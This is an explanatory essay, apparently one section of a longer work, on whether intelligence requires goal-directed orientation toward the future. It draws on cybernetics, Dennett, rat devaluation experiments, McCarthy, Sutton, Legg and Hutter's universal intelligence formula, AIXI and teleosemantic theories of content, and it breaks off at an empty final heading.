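# Does non-biological intelligence require a goal-directed orientation toward future action?

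## What does it mean to be oriented toward the future?

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends toward some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Animals clearly are: they look for food, avoid predators and build nests for eggs they have not yet laid. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether intelligence requires goal-directedness. Some hold that thinking exists for the sake of acting, and that a machine which pursued nothing would not really have a mind. Others hold that a machine could understand, predict and reason without seeking any result. The question now has practical importance because engineers build machines that answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, and it is unclear whether such machines pursue anything, or would have to.

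Part of the disagreement arises because the phrase "oriented toward the future" fits a weather forecast, a reflex and a plan equally well, though they work very differently.

### Four systems and the rain

Prediction is estimating what will happen or what someone will observe, whether or not anyone uses the estimate. For example, a weather program might take in readings of pressure and humidity and print an 80 percent chance of rain by four o'clock. The program does nothing else, and it would print the same number if nobody read it.

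A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees. When rain cools the rooms to 19, the thermostat runs the boiler until the reading is back at 20. This is feedback control, which means acting to reduce the difference between a sensed state and a preferred state. The thermostat responds to the current temperature, with no estimate of the weather or even of the temperature ten minutes from now.

Now suppose that the garden contains a plant that closes its flowers when the air grows humid. Humid air usually precedes rain there, and over many generations the plants that closed early kept their pollen dry and left more seed. Closing before the rain is anticipation, which means behaving now in a way that fits a future event, with or without an explicit model of that event. Because the plant responds to humidity, it doesn't need to represent rain, and a gardener with a humidifier could make it close on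 every cloudless day. Microbes provide real examples of anticipation.

A woman leaving the house hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella to stay dry. Her action is goal-directed, meaning that she chooses it because of the outcome she expects and the value that outcome has for her at the time. If the umbrella has a hole in it, she takes a coat instead. If she is on her way to swim in the lake, she takes neither. She needs no practice to make these changes.

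More broadly, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about even when circumstances change. By that standard the thermostat has a goal, although it chooses nothing. The forecasting program has none, whatever its programmers wanted from it. So a system can have a goal without predicting anything, or predict without having a goal. Both of these systems are very simple, however, so they do not show that a system able to understand and reason could also have one without the other.

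### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a machine could have a purpose in a strict sense came out of engineering work in the Second World War. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Together with Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School, they then published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which gave a general scheme for classifying behaviour by the relation between what goes into an object and what comes out, whatever the object is made of.

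The scheme divides behaviour in successive steps. Behaviour is any change in an object that an outsider can detect. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog has no feedback, because it is over before a nerve signal from the eye could alter it. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object extrapolates, as a cat does when it runs toward where the mouse is going to be. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also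 foresee the path of the stone.

This feedback is negative, meaning that the size of the remaining error controls what the object does next. Rosenblueth and his co-authors supported the comparison between machines and animals with a medical observation. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, corrects too hard and swings back and forth more and more widely. A patient with a diseased cerebellum makes the same widening swings when lifting a glass of water, and spills it. The scheme also removed an old objection to talk of purpose, that it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. In a feedback system the cause is the present error, which exists before the system reaches its goal, if it ever does.

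In this scheme, the thermostat has feedback without prediction, and the woman with the umbrella belongs among the higher orders of prediction. The forecasting program is harder to place because Rosenblueth and colleagues listed prediction only as a subdivision of purposeful behaviour. A device that only forecasts would therefore be grouped with the clock, which they considered orderly but without purpose. They conceded that their divisions were somewhat arbitrary and that others were possible, but the scheme has no separate category for a pure predictor. Anyone who reasons from it will tend to think of prediction only as a means of pursuing a goal.

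Philosophers later raised other objections to the feedback definition. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) reviews the attempts to repair it and judges that they have failed. A definition based on observable behaviour has trouble excluding a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is dropped. It also has trouble including a salmon returning to a home stream that has dried up, because no signals can come from a goal that no longer exists. In addition, the same behaviour usually fits several goals. Okasha thinks the most promising remedy is to look for an internal state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour, though he doubts that this would cover everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

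### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, made successful prediction by an observer the test. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

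Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires works for people nearly all the time, and for most mammals. It also works for a chess computer, whose next move is much easier to predict by assuming it is trying to win than by examining its circuits. Dennett extends the strategy, half in jest, to apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. On his view, any system for which the strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

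An obvious worry is that the strategy can be applied to anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture hall, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey for AI safety researchers, gives a formal version of this worry, which it credits to Rohin Shah. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world according to how desirable it is. For any behaviour, we can assign 1 to the history in which exactly that behaviour occurs and 0 to every other, and the behaviour then maximises the function. So we learn nothing about a system from the bare fact that it can be described as maximising something.

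Dennett replies that the description must add something to what we already know. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so there it adds nothing. It adds little for the thermostat, because an engineer understands the device completely without mentioning wants, and because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specific to heat. As the device gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations fit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that the description is useful because it unifies different behaviors. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, while "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does.

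This answers the charge that goal talk is empty, but it is less useful for explaining what produces a given behaviour. Okasha cites Portia spiders, which hunt by making long detours around obstacles and lose sight of their prey along the way. They appear to survey the ground first, as if planning a route, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. An observer who took the intentional stance would have predicted the detour correctly but been wrong about its cause.

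### A test from animal psychology

Psychologists who study learning in rats faced the same difficulty. When a hungry rat presses a lever and receives food, observers cannot tell from the pressing alone why it presses. It may expect the lever to produce food and want food. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that seeing the lever now triggers the press whether or not the rat expects or wants food.

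Outcome devaluation separates the two explanations. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the early study that became the model for the method. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind regardless of what they did. With the lever removed, the experimenters let each rat eat one of the two kinds and then made the rat ill, repeating this until it refused that kind. Then they returned the lever and counted presses, without delivering any food.

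The test has to be run without food because, if pressing still delivered pellets, the rat could discover during the test that the lever now produces something nasty. Without pellets, any change in its pressing has to come from combining two things it learned separately, that the lever yields this pellet and that this pellet is now repulsive. The rats that had come to dislike the free pellets serve as the control. They had been just as ill, so illness alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

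Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the experiment twice, first with the two foods on separate days and then with the foods alternating within each session. Both times, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats' lever-pressing was therefore goal-directed in the sense that applies to the woman with the umbrella, because it depended on what they expected it to produce and how much they now valued that outcome.

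Earlier attempts had all failed because they used interval schedules, on which food becomes available only after a certain time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food. On a ratio schedule the rate of food is Y = nB, where B is the rate of pressing and n is the chance that a press produces food, so a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as much. On an interval schedule a common approximation is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. As B grows, Y levels off near 1/t, and pressing faster produces almost no extra food. Perez and Dickinson argue that animals learn what an action brings about from the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of food, which is strong on ratio schedules and weak on interval schedules. In support they cite a 1983 experiment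 that matched the groups for the chance of food per press, and then for the rate of food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on ratio schedules.

Long practice can have the same effect as an interval schedule. Adams later trained rats for much longer and found that they went on pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's present value. Researchers dispute how dependably practice produces habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that the result in animals does not always replicate. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that pressed only while a 30-second tone was on. They were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054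 rewarded presses, although rats free to press at any time can form a habit after about 360. Habit formation depended on how predictable the food was. Rats formed a habit if they earned food during every tone, but not if they earned it during a random half of the tones. Bouton also reports that a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control, so the rats evidently still know what the lever does.

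The evidence that long practice creates habits in people is weak. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but three later attempts to replicate one of the human studies it cites, by Tricomi and colleagues, have failed. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for either one or three days to press keys for money, then turned one of the rewards into a loss. The amount of training made no difference, and most students in both groups adjusted. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who kept pressing, in some cases because they had misunderstood the instructions. Someone who presses because they still want the reward looks the same as someone who presses out of habit, so insensitivity to devaluation shows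 a habit only if the experimenters have checked that the outcome lost its value.

Okasha reports that Dickinson's test also requires a goal-directed action to be sensitive to whether it still causes the outcome. Okasha objects that this demands more causal knowledge than acting on beliefs and desires involves. That may be true for animals, but the thermostat shows why such a condition is useful. If someone turns its dial down, it stops heating at once, so in a way it does respond to a change in preference. But if someone wires its switch to a cooler instead of the boiler, it will chill the house indefinitely, because nothing in it registers what the switch brings about.

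### Assigned goals and own goals

How a system pursues a goal is separate from where the goal comes from. An assigned goal is set by a designer or user, while a system's own goal arises from its organisation or needs. Rosenblueth and colleagues came near this distinction when they compared a gun with a target-seeking torpedo. They called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because it steers toward its target, whereas nothing in how a gun works is directed at a purpose, even if someone uses it for one. But people chose ships as the torpedo's target, so its goal is still an assigned one.

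Living things are the clearest candidates for having goals of their own. Mid-century biologists thought organisms had what Okasha, following the biologist Peter Corning, calls "internal purposiveness", a directedness in development and daily activity that natural selection has produced. Selection has no aims, so it does not assign goals in the sense meant here. In the rat experiment, the psychologists arranged what the lever would do, but the rat's need for food was its own.

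A goal can be one's own or set by someone else, and either kind can be pursued by simple or elaborate means. The body keeps the water content of the blood near 90 percent by feedback, without planning, and that goal is the body's own. An employee who plans a delivery around the weather because her manager asked her to is acting in a fully goal-directed way, but her manager set the goal. A machine might therefore plan very well and have only assigned goals.

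### Five claims

People who say that intelligence requires goals may have any of five claims in mind.

- The definition claim is that having goals is part of what "intelligence" means, an idea related to William James's criterion of mind, so that a system without goals could not count as intelligent however much it knew.
- The content claim is that a state inside a system can be about rain, or about anything else, only through its role in guiding action.
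- The stake claim is that a mind must have something to lose, as an organism can lose its life.
- The learning claim is that a system can find out how the world works only by acting in it and observing the results.
- The reasoning claim is that hard reasoning, such as the search for a long proof, needs aims to direct it.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a robot has to push objects to learn how they fall. The learning claim would then hold for it, but once it had learned, its owner could disconnect its arms, and it might go on making good predictions for years without pursuing anything. Or suppose nobody finds a long proof without aiming at one. A machine with nothing of its own at stake could get that aim from a user and lose it when the proof was finished. The definition claim might be true only because of how people use the word "intelligence", and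 it would then leave open what a machine that didn't qualify could know or work out.

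## Is intelligence by definition the ability to reach goals?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James looked for a way to tell which of an animal's movements express a mind and which are merely mechanical. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog swims back down and searches until it finds the rim. Romeo and the frog can change their path to reach the same end, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path and arrive only if nothing happens to block it. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

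James thought physiologists already used this test. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot has been cut off, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, because a fixed reflex would only have moved the stump. James didn't say whether they were right about the frog, but cited them to show that everyone in the dispute used the same test.

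James's criterion is a test for behaviour. He adopted it to mark out his subject "so far as action enters into it", and we can't use it to judge something that reasons without moving. His view of knowledge was broader. *Introduction to William James* quotes his remark that "the knower is an actor", which he opposed to the picture of the mind as a passive mirror. But that is a claim about how knowing works, and it needs a separate argument.

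The test also no longer separates minds from machines. James quotes the German author Liebmann, who thought it absurd to imagine a clock noticing that it was running slow and trying to correct itself. The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and his colleagues discussed in 1943 does something close to that when it changes its path in response to a moving target.

### McCarthy's definition

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, offered a definition that applies to machines. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Reaching a goal usually takes other things too, such as hands, money or the wish to reach it. On this definition, intelligence is the part that works things out, and the wording does not require the same system to supply the rest.

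The programs McCarthy describes fit this reading. A planning program starts with facts about the world and "a statement of a goal", which somebody has to give it. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, and within its limits it did better than practising doctors. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or recovery, so it could not have been aiming at anyone's recovery. A doctor who consulted it would have had that goal, and MYCIN would have done part of the computation needed to reach it.

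McCarthy made only modest claims for his definition. He wrote that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that made no reference to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computations they wanted to call intelligent. He also did not treat intelligence as all-or-nothing, and he considered a program that performs well using a few well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

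### Is predicting the next word a goal?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same definition. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Sutton criticizes large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what these models lack. Sutton said that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that a system without one merely behaves.

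Patel answered that the models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton said that this doesn't count, because a system that predicts tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. Patel conceded that this was not a goal about the external world, but he pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that they surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that mathematics is more like planning and that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof because they are "in some way given that goal". Elsewhere in the interview he called the reward function "arbitrary" and said it might be winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel. So he requires a system to have a goal, but the system doesn't have to come up with the goal itself.

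Sutton argued that intelligence requires a goal because without one, nothing a system does is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. He said that a language model in conversation has no right thing to say and gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Patel replied that during training the model predicts a token and is corrected against the actual one, much as a child tries a word, gets it wrong and tries again. Sutton answered that those corrections come from training data, which is never available once the model is in use. He said the model will not be surprised by anything a user says next, and will not change in response.

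Only one of these two complaints is about goals. The other is that the models stop learning when their developers release them. An engineer could address that by letting a model keep adjusting its predictions to every conversation, but the model would still only be predicting.

Sutton's complaint about goals is hard to reconcile with his example of a standard of truth, in which someone predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. The weather program can do that too. Its predictions about the rain are right or wrong, although it has no influence on the rain and no use for it. Sutton's own design for an agent includes a world model, which predicts what will follow from each action, and he says that the agent learns this model from what it observes and not just from reward. So his argument shows that no action is right or wrong without a goal, but it doesn't show the same for predictions.

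In 2026 Sutton put it more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called having a goal "a central part of the mind", alongside learning, and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That is a rough estimate, and he may have meant only that language is about a quarter of what AI researchers have to solve. But if goals are one central part of intelligence rather than its essence, a system that uses language well and has no goals could still have some intelligence, which is close to what McCarthy thought.

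### A formula for intelligence

The most exact version of the claim that intelligence is by definition the ability to reach goals comes from two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected psychologists' definitions and looked for common features. Most of the definitions describe an individual dealing successfully with an environment, and success implies some objective. Robert Sternberg, for example, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Legg and Hutter summarized the collection as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

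Some of the definitions Legg and Hutter found do not mention goals. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet test, called intelligence the ability to think abstractly. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter reply that these abilities allow people to achieve goals, so their own definition covers them. V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence in 1921 as knowledge and the capacity for it. Legg and Hutter object that a library would then be intelligent, and conclude that a system must be able to use its knowledge for some purpose. But a library's inability to draw inferences from its books may be reason enough to deny that it is intelligent.

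They also considered an agent with no objective at all. They wrote that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that nobody could observe its intelligence, which would make no practical difference. This is true of a system that produces no output, but not of a weather program, whose forecasts anyone can compare with the weather.

Their measure gives every agent a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

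- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the history of what the agent has observed, done and received as reward, and yields its next action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and yields the next observation and the next reward, possibly at random.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
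- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives, which halves with each additional bit.
- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its rewards stay within the cap.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Someone who answers 10 assumes the simpler rule, and an agent that does the same will do well in the environments that carry the most weight. The sum over all environments also penalises specialists. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because chess is one complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others.

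A toy case with two environments shows how the sum works. In the guessing environment, a row of lamps flashes in a repeating pattern, and the agent earns reward for naming the next lamp. In the exploration environment, one of several unmarked levers gives a reward, and the agent has to try them to find it. Suppose the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 3 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic easy. The predictor forecasts very well but hardly ever tries anything new. The controller is fairly good at both.

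| Environment | K | Weight | Predictor | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Exploration | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.2625 | 0.3 |

The controller scores higher, although it is worse at predicting. But the margin is small, and it depends on K. If the shortest program for the exploration environment were one bit longer, that environment's weight would fall to 0.0625, and the predictor would score higher, with 0.25625 to the controller's 0.25. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, which is the basic computer the programs run on. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing this machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but they had found no elegant way to remove it.

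### Whose goal is it?

The predictor's score of 1.0 in the guessing environment is a score for reaching a goal. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. The guess does not affect how the coins land, which was Sutton's reason for denying that prediction is a goal. This lack of effect does not matter in Legg and Hutter's scheme, because the guess is an action and the dollar is a reward.

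Suppose a program has been estimating coin tosses for years without payment, and someone then connects it to the game and pays it a dollar for each correct guess. The program now earns a score for achieving goals, although nothing inside it has changed and it has no use for the dollar. Anyone can turn any predictor into a goal-achiever this way, so a pure predictor can be intelligent on this definition. The remaining dispute is whether the goal has to be the system's own.

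Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out the agent's own goals. They locate the goal in the environment, because the environment determines when reward arrives. They concede that this is artificial if the environment is the whole universe, which does not define rewards for a particular agent. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the pain arises inside the person. A more accurate scheme, they say, would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards. They would not give the agent complete control of this system, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever.

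Oddly, a system that has its own goals can score badly because it pursues them. A mathematician who finds the lamps tedious and presses buttons at random while thinking about a proof would score near the bottom. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem in testing animals. Nobody can tell a rat what the task is, and it has to work that out from the rewards, so a poor result may mean either that it couldn't solve the task or that it never discovered what the task was. They accept the same difficulty for machines, since some machines may not understand instructions either.

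### The same predictions with and without reward

Legg and Hutter's measure grew out of a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff began publishing in 1964. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, and it includes no actions or rewards. It takes every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and combines their predictions according to those weights.

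AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, adds both. It weights possible environments by their simplicity in the same way and discards those that do not fit its history. It then works out what observations and rewards might follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ. Neither ideal can run on a real computer, because no program can calculate K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes Υ itself as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

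Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows what the reward contributes. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. Once at the top, it slides down on the next turn, whatever it does, and receives sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom. A perfect predictor could report exactly what follows from resting and from climbing, but it would have no basis for choosing between them. If someone removed the reward from AIXI, it could still predict everything about the slide that it could before, given the same history, but it too would have no basis for choosing.

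Legg and Hutter do not accept a test of prediction as a full test of intelligence. In the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, the subject gives the next item in sequences of known complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. Legg and Hutter praise it as the only formal definition that had yet produced a usable test. But they object that the subject never has to interact with anything, and that success in the real world takes more than an "insightful spectator". That is a good reason to want a different test for a robot, but it assumes that intelligence means success in the real world. Anyone who says intelligence is by definition the ability to reach goals has to establish that first.

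### Definitions without own goals

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, summarises this as a measure of how well a system learns and generalises, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after fifty games and another reaches it after five thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure, other things being equal. The definition still involves a standard of success, because someone has to decide what counts as playing well. But a teacher can set that standard, and the learner need not care about chess.

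Other definitions rest on prediction. Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with a test of how far a program can compress text. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to whatever is likely to come next, so compressing well and predicting well are mathematically equivalent. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can draw on their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. Legg and Hutter agreed that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, but they doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

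*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including IQ, reward and learning efficiency, and finds that those based on prediction explain the most and are practical to test. But Chen argues that they don't explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefit, and therefore proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The second ability again requires a beneficiary. The weather program gains nothing from its forecasts, so it would have only the first ability, however accurate they became.

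Djordjevic also thinks prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, because a system could perfectly track irrelevant fluctuations without being intelligent. To explain relevance, he imagines three agents that each see two random bits. One bit determines which action will keep the agent going, and the other is noise. The first agent stores the important bit. The second memorises every combination, so it stores the noise too. The third stores only the noise, and by Djordjevic's measure it holds no useful information.

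Which bit is useful depends on a criterion that Djordjevic treats as an adjustable part of the framework. For an organism it may be survival, and for a machine it may be a goal that people specify. If someone changes the criterion so that the noise bit determines the right action, the third agent holds one bit of useful information and the first holds none, though neither has changed internally. So "useful", in this definition, describes the relation between a system and whoever or whatever sets the criterion. Some predictions that serve no practical end are also hard to make. An astronomer who works out when a distant star will next dim is using intelligence even if nobody's survival depends on the answer.

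### What a definition can settle

Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same kind of problem in defining probability. Carnap argued that when a concept is vague, we can ask only whether one definition is more satisfactory than another, not whether it is right or wrong. A good definition is fairly close to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and fruitful, which means that it helps people formulate general laws. It may depart from usage if enough is gained, as when zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales and seals.

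By these standards, "the ability to achieve goals" is a good definition of intelligence. It fits much of what psychologists have meant by the word, and Legg and Hutter showed that it can be made exact. A company choosing a robot to work in unfamiliar buildings should want to know something like the robot's Υ. But McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's do not require a system to have goals of its own, and neither do Sutton's examples. Sternberg's definition does, but he was describing people, who all have goals of their own. So anyone who wants to deny that a machine is intelligent because its goals come from a user needs a further argument, such as that a mind must have something at stake.

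Carnap also found that scholars who attacked one another's definitions of probability were often talking about different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may likewise refer to two concepts, one for working out how things are and the other for getting things done. They usually go together in people, which would explain why we use one word for both.

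If so, Sutton and Patel could settle part of their argument by each saying which definition of intelligence they mean. They would still disagree about the facts. Patel thinks that language models have built robust world models from text, while Sutton thinks they can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. An experimenter could begin to test this by asking a model what will happen in an unfamiliar situation and comparing its prediction with the result.

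## Could there be a mind that never acts?

Such a comparison assumes the model's answer is about the unfamiliar situation. Someone who accepts the content claim, that a state can be about something only through its role in guiding action, might deny this. On that view, a system that never acted would have no beliefs, even if its output closely matched the weather.

Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* that every representation, whether a belief, a sentence or a map, divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that make it false. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false otherwise. Correlation alone does not explain what makes a pattern of brain activity true or false of anything. Smoke usually comes with fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not mistaken. A belief can be mistaken, so a theory of content has to find a standard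 that a state can fail to meet. Actions can fail, and several philosophers have looked for the standard there.

### Maps to steer by

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote about a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful exactly when some claim is true might be called a belief in that claim, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful. Two years later he described a basic belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer".

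J. T. Whyte developed this into a theory called success semantics. According to Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics*, an agent's state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. Suppose a state in a man's brain makes him go to the fridge when he wants milk, whether for his tea or for the baby. Both trips succeed if there is milk in the fridge, so the state is the belief that there is milk in the fridge. We have to consider more than one desire because if he only ever wanted something for his tea, cream would do as well.

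However, milk in the fridge does not guarantee success. The door also has to open, and the man may never have had a belief about the door. The theory also explains beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so it needs a separate account of what makes a desire a desire for milk. For basic desires, Whyte's answer was roughly that getting the desired thing ends the desire and makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to getting it. He needed the second condition because a hard blow to the stomach can also end a craving for cherries, but it does not make the agent more likely to repeat what led to the blow. He thought the account still needed repair. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the problems of success semantics remain unsolved.

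### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet, and the same cells in its visual system fire in both cases. If the firing means only "small dark moving thing", the frog sees the pellet correctly, but if it means "food", the frog is wrong.

Ramsey's suggestion favours reading the signal as "food", since snapping is useful only if the thing is edible. Whyte's theory is harder to apply because it assumes that a belief can combine with many different desires, as the man's belief about the milk does, but the frog's signal leads only to a snap.

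In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that an indicator becomes a representation when learning recruits it to cause movement. A state indicates a condition if, in normal surroundings, it occurs only when that condition holds, as the number of rings in a tree indicates its age. Suppose a frog snaps at bees and they sting it. Some state in its brain already occurs when bees fly past, and normally only then. After a few stings, that state begins to make the frog hold still, and it acquires this effect because of what it indicates. The state now has the function of indicating bees, and it can fail at this, for example if a harmless striped fly triggers it and the frog lets the fly go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske held that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs drive this kind of learning.

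But the frog did not learn to snap at flies. Dretske thought that natural selection explains why frogs with this wiring exist, but that the meaning of the signal does not explain why an individual frog snaps. So on his account, the fly signal is not a belief.

Ruth Millikan doesn't require learning, because she thinks evolution can also give a signal a job. She works out what a signal means by asking what has to be true for the parts of the animal that use it to do their jobs. The tongues and stomachs of a frog's ancestors fed them only when they caught food, so the frog's signal means that food is there, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. The signal can have this meaning even if it is often false. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, reports her objection that many representations, such as the warning signals of very cautious animals, are not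 natural signs of what they represent.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, compares two uses of a list. A shopping list is directive, because the contents of the bag should come to match it. An inventory of the bag is descriptive, because it should match the contents. She proposes that some representations are both at once, like the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* that faces both ways. The frog's signal seems to be one of these. It represents food at a certain place and directs the frog to snap there, without a separate step in which the frog decides whether it wants the food. Millikan argues that purely descriptive representations are useful only to an animal that can combine them with representations of its goals.

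This makes it plausible that the earliest representations guided action. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have focused on states that represent what the world is like, even though neuroscientists regularly attribute motor commands and error signals to the brain. Millikan's argument about usefulness explains why animals have representations, but a state that was no use to a frog might still be about something.

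The frog shows that action can supply a standard of error, but the content claim needs the stronger premise that nothing else can. Forecasts can be wrong too. Suppose a weather program corrects its internal settings after every bad forecast until one of them reliably tracks humidity. Another part of the program then uses that setting to produce the next forecast, which goes wrong if the setting is wrong. This resembles Millikan's account of the frog, with a forecast in place of a snap. Philosophers who hold that meaning requires a living body would reject the example, but they would reject it even if the program controlled a robot.

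### The Weather Watchers

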